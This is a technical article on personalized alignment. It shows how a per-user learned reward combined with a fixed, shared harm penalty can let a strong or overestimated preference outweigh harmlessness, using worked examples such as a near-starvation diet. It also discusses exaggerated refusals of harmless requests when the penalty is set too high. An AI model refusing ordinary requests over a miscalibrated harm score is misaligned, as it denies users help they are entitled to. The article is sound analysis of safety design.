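# How strong personal preferences can outweigh a harmlessness penalty

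## How a personal reward and a harm penalty are combined

Developers adapt language models to human preferences by training them on a reward, a score that a second model gives each response and that should be higher for responses people prefer. In personalized alignment, each user has a separate reward, learned from that user's own choices. Some users will prefer responses that could hurt them or someone else, so a designer may subtract a harm penalty, computed by a scoring model that all users share. The penalty lowers the total score of a harmful response but does not rule the response out.

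Suppose two users ask how to lose ten kilos in the month before a wedding. The model can recommend either a moderate plan, with a warning that the goal is out of reach, or a near-starvation diet. The shared harm model scores the plan 0 for harm and the diet 2. The designer weights harm at 1.5 for every user, so the diet loses 3 points. The first user slightly prefers drastic advice, and the second has chosen it almost every time.

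| | Moderate plan | Near-starvation diet |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 |
| Second user | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 |

A model that picks the higher total gives the first user the moderate plan and the second user the diet, even though the harm score and its weight are the same in both rows. The numbers are invented, but the components are standard.

### Learning a reward from choices

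The raw material is a set of comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. To turn such picks into scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden positive strength and takes the probability of choosing a response to be its share of the two strengths. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes each strength as $e^{r}$, which gives the usual form:

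$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the difference in score is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either response. When it is 1, they pick the better-scoring response about 73% of the time, and when it is 5, they pick it 99.3% of the time. The two users above have differences of 1 and 5, so one leans towards drastic advice and the other almost always picks it.

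The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the recorded pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. It also doesn't change which response scores highest, with or without a penalty. The scores have no upper or lower limit, however, and this matters when subtracting a penalty from them.

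### Making the reward personal

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices. If one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, the pooled model gives both answers about the same score and satisfies neither user (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). A personal reward $r_u(x,y)$ keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but lets the score depend on the user $u$.

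The most direct way to learn a personal reward is to fit one model per user. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes a small separate network for each user as a baseline. PRISM, a widely used collection of conversations in which participants judged chatbot responses, has about six dialogues per user in the version used in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model fitted from scratch to so little data will overfit, and each new user adds another model to store.

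Much recent work therefore shares most of the model and gives each user only a short vector of numbers. In one common version the personal reward is a weighted sum of basis rewards that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

One basis reward $\phi_k$ might score conciseness and another formality, and the weights $w_{u,k}$ represent the user's taste. Lee and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. They estimate a new user's weights from a few choices in a single pass, and they model some users as more uncertain than others because people differ in how consistently they prefer one style. Cai and colleagues use just two basis rewards and learn starting weights from which one gradient step on a new user's choices yields a usable reward. Their gradient steps don't constrain the sum of the weights, so a user's choices can change the overall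 size of the reward as well as its mix.

A reward model can also be given a few of the user's past choices in its input, with its parameters left unchanged. This method is popular and takes little compute, but it works less well than one would hope. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on these examples, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the predictions that had been right before the swap changed. The models did use the examples, which raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but they seem to have relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked before. Wang and colleagues instead encode the choices in a small set of user-specific weights when the model is used. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that reads the user's history, writes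 a persona and a weighted scoring rubric, and then grades each response against the rubric.

The standard measure of personal reward models is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the response the user chose gets the higher score. The gains from personalization are modest. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues reach 65.3%, against 64.4% for a Bradley–Terry model with no personal part. But accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so multiplying one user's rewards by ten leaves it unchanged, even though this cuts the relative weight of a fixed penalty to a tenth.

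### From a score to behaviour

A reward changes nothing until something acts on it. In training, the usual objective is to raise the expected reward while staying close to the model one started from, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution over responses has drifted from the old one, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The leash exists because a learned reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it too hard gets worse. Lambert derives the exact solution. Writing the divergence as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and folding the reward into the same logarithm turns the whole objective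 into the divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. The divergence is smallest when the two coincide, so

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is the old model with each response reweighted by its reward. A response that scores 5 points above another has its relative odds multiplied by about 148 if $\beta=1$, and by about 2.7 if $\beta=5$.

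Best-of-N selection uses the reward without training the language model. The model generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The main limit on the reward's influence is that the selected response must be one of the N generated.

For personal rewards, the choice between these routes depends largely on how much computation they need. Rezk and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning for each user separately is infeasible at scale, and that personal rewards will mostly be applied while the model is generating. They consider best-of-N too slow, so they study reward-guided decoding, which adds a weighted reward to the log-probability of each candidate next word fragment. They also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it steers. In one set of tests, the rank correlation between that accuracy and the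 steered model's ability to tell preferred from rejected responses was between 0.08 and 0.31. A score that favours a response therefore pushes the model towards it, but how strongly is uncertain.

### Subtracting the harm cost

The combined objective replaces the plain reward with

$$r_u(x,y)-\lambda\, c(x,y)$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the harm cost, shared by all users and higher for more harmful responses, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The difference goes wherever $r$ stood before, in the KL-regularized objective or in the ranking for best-of-N.

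The combined score is practical because it is a single number, which existing training and selection code is built to use. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties for hard requirements, but concede that these penalties fit standard pipelines without extra machinery and need barely more computation per step than training with no requirement. The combined score also suits personalization, because the designer can train the harm model once on a large set of labels and reuse it for everyone, adding only a new $r_u$ for each new user. With six dialogues per person, there would be too little data to learn a separate harm score for each user.

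It is hard to say how often designers build personalized systems in exactly this way, and the evidence is indirect. Work on personal reward models tends only to predict people's choices. Cai and colleagues state that their framework does not explicitly enforce safety constraints. They suggest adding constraints during training or pairing the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) is the nearest formal match. It studies agents that act in a sequence of steps, and defines each person's utility as a personal reward plus a safety penalty common to all. The paper warns that the weight between a new task reward and the learned safety score needs careful tuning when their numerical scales differ a lot.

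Composite rewards are common for language models without personalization. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a training reward with five parts, including a safety reward, a compliance reward and a penalty for faulty formatting. The safety reward is worth at most 1.5 points on harmful prompts and 0.5 on sensitive ones. Its designers chose those sizes by hand, but the size of a learned personal reward cannot be set that way.

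### A price and a limit

An additive penalty puts a price on harm: one unit of harm cost cancels $\lambda$ units of personal reward, and a response that earns more than that comes out ahead. A constraint sets a limit instead. The designer names a level of harm $\tau$ and asks for the most rewarding behaviour that stays within it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the standard form, which is the KL-regularized objective above with the added condition

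$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau$$

The best-known version for language models comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response safe or harmful. A limit on harm needs a fixed zero, which a Bradley–Terry score lacks, so Dai and colleagues used the labels to add a term to the loss that pushes the harm score (which they call "cost") above zero for harmful responses and below it for safe ones. They first state the goal as a score of at most zero for every response. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead, which still allows individual harmful responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after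 training that checks, at a chosen confidence level, whether the model meets the limit.

To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which has the same form as the additive penalty. But their $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. This lets the designer set the amount of harm directly, rather than fix $\lambda$ and accept whatever amount of harm results.

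Ramirez and colleagues think that this second arrangement is the wrong default for anything non-negotiable. A penalty coefficient, they write, "has no meaning on its own", because it only weighs one quantity against another, and the two may be in different units. Lowering it relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning. A model that was supposed to produce no unsafe responses may end up giving a few in exchange for a little helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade. Finding a coefficient that gives the desired result is also slow. In their example, a network had to lose half its parameters, and it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that came close to that target. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, where the designer wants a trade.

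Their further point, that sometimes no coefficient reproduces a given limit, depends on the problem being non-convex. Training a neural network is non-convex, but the idealized KL-regularized problem, where any distribution over responses can be chosen, is convex. In that problem, for any single user and any limit the model can meet with room to spare, some value of $\lambda$ gives the same behaviour as the limit. The penalty form therefore need not be at fault, but the right value of $\lambda$ depends on $r_u$ and so differs between users. In the wedding example, a weight of 3 would have kept the second user on the moderate plan, but it would have made the model more timid than necessary with the first.

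Using the same $\lambda$ for everyone therefore sets a different limit for each user, and nobody chose those limits. The designer sets $\lambda$ once, while the size of $r_u$ comes from fitting a model to a few of one person's choices, without taking the harm penalty into account.

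## How large a preference must be to outweigh the penalty

Take one prompt with two possible responses, a harmful one $y_h$ and a safe one $y_s$. The reward gap is $\Delta r = r_u(x,y_h)-r_u(x,y_s)$. The cost gap is $\Delta c = c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_s)$, which is positive as long as the harm model gets the order right. The harmful response has the higher combined score when

$$r_u(x,y_h)-\lambda\, c(x,y_h) \;>\; r_u(x,y_s)-\lambda\, c(x,y_s)$$

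Moving the rewards to one side and the costs to the other gives

$$\Delta r > \lambda\,\Delta c$$

This is the condition for an override, in which the personal reward makes a harmful response score higher than the safe one despite the penalty. In the wedding example, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The first user's gap is 1 and the second's is 5, so only the second user gets the diet.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of $\Delta r$ means the user picks the harmful response at odds of $e^{\Delta r}$ to 1. A preference therefore outweighs a 3-point penalty if the user would pick the harmful response more than about 95% of the time, and a 10-point penalty if the odds exceed about 22,000 to 1. In practice, a weaker preference could outweigh even the 10-point penalty, because a reward model fitted to one person's few choices may, as Cai and colleagues warn, amplify preference extremes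 and so overstate the gap.

The override is a case of a more general problem with adding scores, where a very good score on one property makes up for a bad score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two properties, which we can take to be helpfulness and harmlessness. Each response is compared with a reference response that counts as good enough. People judge one response better than the reference 90% of the time on both properties. They judge another better 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% of the time on harmlessness. Each response's raw scores add up to 4.4, so training on the sum does not favor the first.

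Best-of-N selection applies the inequality directly, but only to the responses the model generates. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns a given response with probability exactly $F^N-(F^-)^N$, where $F$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that response and $F^-$ the chance that it scores lower. For the top-scoring response, this is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance of generating it in one draw. If the model produces the harmful response once for every 1,000 safe ones, and the harmful response has the top score, the user sees it 1.6% of the time with N = 16, 6% with N = 64 and 63% with N = 1,000. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a preference that barely outweighs the penalty has the same effect as one that outweighs it by a margin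 ten times as large.

### How the starting model raises the threshold

In KL-regularized training the size of the gap does matter. The optimal policy keeps its earlier form, with the combined score in place of the reward, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove for a general reward and a fixed $\lambda$ in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_u(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

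*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model during generation, proves that a KL-regularized objective of this kind has only one optimum for any $\beta>0$, so training that fully succeeds must reach that optimum.

Dividing the probability of the harmful response by that of the safe one removes the normalizing constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_s\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r-\lambda\,\Delta c}{\beta}\right)$$

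Training multiplies the odds of the harmful response by a factor that depends on how far the reward gap exceeds the penalty. If the gap equals the penalty, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If the gap is larger, training makes the harmful response more likely, though it may still be rare.

It becomes the likelier of the two when the odds pass 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gap gives

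$$\Delta r \;>\; \lambda\,\Delta c+\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}$$

The second term on the right is the protection provided by the starting model's tendency to avoid harmful responses. It does not depend on the harm model, and it shrinks in proportion to $\beta$.

Suppose $\lambda=5$ and $\Delta c=1$, and the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to give the safe response as the harmful one. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the threshold is 5 + 6.9 = 11.9 at $\beta=1$ and 5 + 0.69, or about 5.7, at $\beta=0.1$. The trained model's chances of giving the harmful response to four users with different gaps are as follows.

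| Reward gap | How often the user would pick the harmful response | Chance of harm at β = 1 | Chance of harm at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.006% | practically 0 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 99.999% |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 52% | practically 100% |

The starting model gives the harmful response about 0.1% of the time. At either value of $\beta$, training lowers this rate for the first two users and raises it for the other two, but the rate changes more when $\beta$ is smaller. The user with a gap of 6.9 still gets the safe response more than 99% of the time at $\beta=1$, even though the combined score favours the harmful one, but gets the harmful response almost every time at $\beta=0.1$.

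A smaller $\beta$ makes harm even rarer for users below the line, but it also makes the chance of harm rise much more abruptly with the reward gap. That chance climbs from 1% to 99% as the gap grows by $9.2\beta$, which is 9.2 points at $\beta=1$ and less than one point at $\beta=0.1$. The users with gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 would pick the harmful response 99 and 99.9 times in 100, respectively. Over twenty recorded choices, each would most likely pick it every time, so a designer could hardly tell them apart. Yet at $\beta=0.1$, the user with the smaller gap gets the harmful response about once in 55,000 answers, while the other gets it almost always.

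*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) counts weak regularization, meaning a small $\beta$, among the commonly used settings. The paper traces trained models' loss of variety to the same exponential, which turns a linear difference in reward into an exponential difference in probability. According to the paper, effectively a single solution remains when the coefficient is 0.001. In the example above, that coefficient would put the threshold at 5.007, and the climb from 1% to 99% would take less than a hundredth of a point.

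*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for pass-or-fail rewards. As $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in how close two policies are to the starting model. The only firm limit is that a response with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the policy as concentrating, when $\beta$ is small, on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model supports. The zero-probability limit offers little protection in language models, because they give almost any text some probability, however small.

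A small $\beta$ also makes little use of earlier safety training. Suppose that an unusual wording of the request leaves the starting model only 10 times as likely to give the safe response as the unsafe one, instead of 1,000 times. The threshold drops from 11.9 to 7.3 at $\beta=1$, but only from 5.7 to 5.2 at $\beta=0.1$. The starting model's tendency toward the safe response accounted for much of the threshold at $\beta=1$ but little of it at $\beta=0.1$.

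These figures rest on two simplifications. First, a real prompt has a vast number of possible responses, so $y_h$ and $y_s$ are better read as groups of responses with similar scores, and the reference odds as the odds between those groups. Second, the formula describes the exact optimum over whole responses, which reward-guided decoding only approximates. Chittepu and colleagues explain that computing the exact probabilities for the next word fragment would require a sum over every possible continuation, which is infeasible.

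### The best safe alternative

A prompt usually has many safe responses, and the harmful one has to beat all of them. The gap that counts is therefore the gap to the best safe response, the one with the highest combined score:

$$r_u(x,y_h)-\lambda\,c(x,y_h)\;>\;\max_{y\ \text{safe}}\big[r_u(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)\big]$$

A preference for a style, however strong, doesn't help a harmful response outweigh the penalty if a safe response can satisfy it equally well. A third user with the same wedding coming up loves blunt orders and has a slight taste for drastic advice, so the personal reward gives 8 points for bluntness and 1 for drastic advice. A gentle version of the moderate plan scores 0 and a blunt near-starvation diet scores 9, a gap three times the penalty of 3. But the model can also write the moderate plan bluntly. That version scores 8 and carries no penalty, while the diet scores 9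 − 3 = 6, so the user gets the blunt moderate plan. If bluntness were worth 80 points, the plan would still win by 80 to 78.

This fits an ethical distinction in Gârbacea's *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026). Gârbacea considers style, tone, length and format fit to personalize because they mostly affect only the user, but wants content that could harm users or third parties to stay the same for everyone, whatever they prefer. An additive penalty allows stylistic personalization however strong the preference, but it prevents harmful personalization only while the preference for harmful content stays below $\lambda\Delta c$.

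The blunt moderate plan can win only if the reward model has learned to distinguish bluntness from drastic advice. If every blunt answer in the user's history was also drastic, the user's choices could reflect a preference for either, and the plan may not get its 8 points. The model that writes the responses must also be able to produce the plan. Best-of-N with four draws can select it only if it appears among the four, and KL-regularized training puts it at a disadvantage if the starting model rarely writes such plans.

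A refusal is often a poor alternative. The first user's rewards were 0.5 for the moderate plan and 1.5 for the diet. Suppose a refusal scores −2.5. If the model can offer the plan, the plan wins easily. If it can only refuse or supply the diet, the reward gap is 4 instead of 1, and the diet wins, scoring −1.5 after the penalty against −2.5 for the refusal. Most of the preference that outweighs the penalty here is for getting any answer, which nearly everyone shares.

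Better safe answers can therefore prevent some overrides without any change to $\lambda$. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that counts indirect help toward a model's helpfulness score. When a model shouldn't do what the user asks, it can still earn a high score by offering a safe alternative that leaves out operational detail. The method doesn't include personal rewards. Whether such answers would narrow the gap for a particular user depends on how much that user likes them, and someone who wants the harmful content itself may like them little better than a refusal.

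### A penalty large enough for every user

A designer might hope to set the penalty so high that no user's preference can outweigh it. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown work out how high that would be for their step-by-step agents. A trajectory consists of $L$ steps. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, and user $z$ values this at $r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)$. Every unsafe step also costs every user the same amount $K$. Their Theorem 4.2 states that if

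$$K>2L\,\max_{s,a,z}\,|r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)|$$

then every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one.

The proof compares the least attractive safe trajectory with the most attractive unsafe one. Let $R$ be the largest absolute value that the personal reward can take. The safe trajectory loses $R$ at each of its $L$ steps, for a total of $-LR$. The unsafe trajectory gains $R$ at every step but incurs the penalty $K$ at least once, so it totals at most $LR-K$. The safe trajectory has the higher total whenever $-LR>LR-K$, or equivalently $K>2LR$.

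The second part of the theorem concerns a single reward model fitted to unlimited choices pooled from all users. This model ranks trajectories by the average share of comparisons each would win. If every user prefers the safe trajectory, it wins the larger share, so the pooled model also ranks it higher.

For a language model whose reward scores a whole response at once, $L$ is 1 and $\lambda\Delta c$ corresponds to $K$. If every personal reward lies between −6 and 6, a penalty of more than 12 points prevents an override for every user. An agent that collects such a reward at each of ten steps would need a penalty of more than 120 points, because a single unsafe step might lead to higher rewards at all the others.

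The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Adding 100 to all of a user's rewards changes none of that user's preferences, but it raises the required $K$ by 200 per step. Only the largest possible reward gap between two responses matters, and that gap cannot exceed $2R$ and may be much smaller.

No finite penalty gives the guarantee unless that gap is bounded. For any penalty $K$, a user with a reward gap of $K+1$ will get a combined score that favours the harmful response by one point. The standard way of learning personal rewards allows for such a user, because Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit. A designer could compute the largest gap among existing users on a fixed set of responses and set the penalty just above it, but a new user or a new response may produce a larger gap.

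Related results also assume a bounded reward. Chittepu and colleagues assume that both the reward and the cost are bounded, and their guarantee for estimating $\lambda$ from samples weakens exponentially as the bound on the reward grows relative to $\beta$. A theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) on a penalty that applies only above a limit also needs a maximum reward. Lin and Brown describe the ideal $K$ as infinite. In their small test with language, the personal reward is either 0 or 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and a suitable penalty is easy to find.

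Lin and Brown's $K$ also has a different origin from a designer's $\lambda$. It represents an aversion to unsafe acts that the users share, and they want to infer it from the users' choices. In a personalized system, the designer imposes the penalty on people who may not share that aversion. The arithmetic is the same, but the designer can't use the choices of a user who doesn't mind the harm to set the penalty.

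The theorem also treats harm as all or nothing. With graded costs, for any fixed $\lambda$, the penalty is small if the response is only slightly harmful. If the largest reward gap is 12 and a harmful response has a cost only 0.1 higher than the best safe one, $\lambda$ must exceed 120 to rule it out. Lin and Brown therefore weaken the claim for graded costs, so users agree only on avoiding steps whose cost is above some high threshold. They also consider users who agree on what is harmful but tolerate different total amounts of it. These users can agree only on the most tolerant user's limit.

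### What a larger weight costs

A huge $\lambda$ can do damage because learned harm scores contain errors, and $\lambda$ multiplies those errors. If the harm score were perfect, every harmless response would have a penalty of exactly 0, and the personal reward alone would determine the ranking among harmless responses, however large $\lambda$ was.

Suppose someone asks how to kill a process that has frozen their computer. Because of the word "kill", the harm model mistakenly gives the correct answer a harm score of 0.5, against 0 for a refusal. The user prefers the answer by 4.6 points. At $\lambda=5$, the penalty is 2.5 points and the answer still wins. At $\lambda=15$, which would be enough to stop the user with a gap of 12 in the earlier example, the penalty is 7.5 points and the user gets a refusal. The same override inequality applies, but here the penalty wrongly outweighs the preference.

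If $\lambda$ keeps growing, the harm score eventually determines almost every choice, even between harmless answers, because their learned scores will rarely be exactly equal. At $\lambda=1{,}000$, a difference of 0.01, which is probably noise, offsets 10 points of personal reward. The model would then give most users whichever answer the harm model scored lowest, with little personalization left.

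Evidence that this happens in practice comes mostly from ordinary safety training, without personal rewards. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to harmful and harmless requests, notes that stronger safety optimization can lead to exaggerated refusals of harmless prompts, often because a model has overgeneralized from wording or meaning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) observes that models often become less helpful on harmless prompts as they become safer against malicious ones, and finds that existing remedies only partly solve the problem. These papers support the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate how much a given increase in $\lambda$ would reduce usefulness. Chittepu and colleagues did vary $\lambda$, again with one reward for everyone, and found that raising it above the calibrated value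 reduced helpfulness with little gain in harmlessness.

One way to limit the damage is to stop applying the same safety objective to every prompt. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, it takes the lowest of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a very safe but useless answer can't score well. This depends on sorting the prompts correctly, and a crude classifier would misclassify a prompt like the request about the frozen computer.

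Raising $\lambda$ also has the least effect, at first, on the users it is meant to restrain. Chittepu and colleagues show that, under the optimal policy, the average harm cost falls as $\lambda$ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$. When a model gives someone the harmful response nearly every time, the cost hardly varies, so a somewhat larger penalty changes almost nothing. For the user with a gap of 12, at $\beta=0.1$ and with the same reference odds as before, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 11 still leaves a 96% chance of the harmful response, but raising it to 12 cuts the chance to 0.1%.

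By then, other users have already lost useful answers because of the increases, starting with those with mild preferences. A user who prefers the correct answer about the frozen computer to a refusal by 2.2 points would choose it 90% of the time, but best-of-N selection stops returning it once $\lambda$ passes 4.4.

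## Why learned personal rewards become extreme

Whether a harmlessness penalty holds depends on the size of the reward gap. Training infers this gap from the responses users picked, without asking them how much they value, for example, a drastic diet. The inferred gap can be very large even for people with ordinary tastes.

### Consistency of choice

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who picks one response over another with probability $p$ has a reward gap of

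$$\Delta r=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula produces the earlier gaps of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 for 90%, 99% and 99.9% agreement. Near certainty, it turns tiny differences in behaviour into large differences in reward. Going from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds 2.3 points, as much as going from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out this property of the usual training objective and suggest it may be undesirable.

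The formula doesn't include how much a choice matters to the user. Someone who grew up with the metric system may pick a recipe in grams over one in ounces 999 times in 1,000, yet hardly mind an occasional recipe in ounces. The same person may be unsure whether a letter to an estranged brother should apologize, pick the apologetic draft 60% of the time, and care deeply about the result. The gap is 6.9 for the recipe and 0.4 for the letter.

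A derivation in Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, makes the reason explicit. Suppose that each time a user compares two responses, the appeal of each is its true value $v$ plus some random noise with spread $b$. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking the first response is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{v_1-v_2}{b}\right)$$

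Choices depend only on the ratio of preference strength to noise spread $b$, so the learned reward gap equals that ratio. For example, two users might both value the drastic answer 2 units more than the moderate one, but one is a distracted reader with a noise spread of 1 and the other a careful reader with a spread of 0.25. The distracted reader picks the drastic answer 88% of the time and gets a reward gap of 2, while the careful reader picks it 99.97% of the time and gets a gap of 8. A 5-point penalty on the drastic answer outweighs the first gap but not the second, even though both users prefer that answer equally strongly.

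How consistently a user chooses is some indication of how much the choice matters to them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) cites survey research in which people gave less stable answers when they had no strong attitude or little investment in the subject. A large reward gap is therefore some evidence that the user cares, but it is weak evidence because easy, trivial choices also produce large gaps.

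### When choices leave the scale open

Multiplying a user's rewards, unlike adding a constant to them, changes the probabilities of the user's choices. Suppose a user picks the drastic answer over the moderate one in nine of ten choices. If the drastic answer's reward is 2.2 higher, the probability of exactly that sequence of choices is 3.9%. Doubling the gap to 4.4 lowers this to 1.1%, because a user with so large a gap would rarely pick the moderate answer even once. The one moderate choice therefore limits how large the learned rewards become.

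If the user picks the drastic answer all ten times, the maximum-likelihood reward gap is infinite. The probability of those ten choices is 35% at a gap of 2.2 and 88% at 4.4, and it approaches 100% as the gap grows. The same is true of a set of different comparisons. Whenever a reward function ranks every recorded pair correctly, multiplying it by any number above 1 fits the record even better.

The point about infinite gaps comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proposed identity preference optimization, a training method with bounded preferences, to address the problem. They take two responses, one of which people always prefer, and put the resulting infinite gap into the formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy. The rejected response gets zero probability whatever the KL coefficient is. The more deterministic the preferences, the less the KL term restrains the model. A harm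 penalty doesn't help either, because an infinite gap minus $\lambda\Delta c$ is still infinite.

This can happen even when the user isn't perfectly consistent. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note, someone with a true preference of 80% can easily look like someone with a preference of 100% in a small sample. A preference of 80% corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.4, but about 26% of such users will make the same choice six times in a row, and for them the estimated gap is infinite. Contradictions are also hard to record. Sun and colleagues observe that preference data for language models typically compare each response only once, so a user can't choose differently on the same pair later. Any inconsistency has to show up across different prompts and responses, where a flexible model can often find a rule that explains every choice.

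Personalization removes another source of noise, disagreement between people. Suppose 80% of users always pick a casual answer and the other 20% always pick a formal one. A model fitted to their pooled choices learns a reward gap of 1.4. Separate models for the same users are fitted only to unanimous choices, so their gaps can grow without limit in either direction. In the standard reading of the Bradley–Terry model, as described by Sun and colleagues, each person's choice is deterministic and all the randomness comes from sampling different people. Fitting the model to one person then removes the noise that set its scale. Sun and colleagues add that one can also derive the model from randomness within a person's own choices, and a personal reward has to rely on this second reading.

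In practice, training stops while a reward model's outputs are still finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models end up underfit when the recorded preferences are all 0 or 1, and that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the final policy near the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, loses that protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise argues that the reward implicit in DPO is unbounded and can dominate the KL term.

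Underfitting keeps the gap finite, but its size then depends on the training settings. For a user who always picks the drastic answer, if the gap starts at 0 and gradient descent reduces the loss with a step size of 0.1, the gap is about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. These are the gaps for 90%, 99% and 99.9% agreement, but here only the length of training differs.

### Repeating one preference

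Designers usually add a regularization term that makes large rewards costly. It keeps the gap finite but doesn't necessarily keep it below the penalty. Suppose a user makes the same choice $n$ times, and training minimizes

$$n\log\!\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)+0.05\,\Delta^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The first term falls as the gap grows, and the second rises. At the minimum the two effects balance, which happens when

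$$\frac{n}{1+e^{\Delta}}=0.1\,\Delta$$

Solving this numerically gives the following gaps.

| Identical choices | Reward gap | Implied chance of the same choice next time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 99.93% |

With $\lambda=5$ and a cost gap of 1, the preference outweighs the penalty from the 75th choice onwards. Someone who asks for diet advice every day reaches that point in two and a half months, while someone who asks once a month takes more than six years, even if both feel the same about drastic diets.

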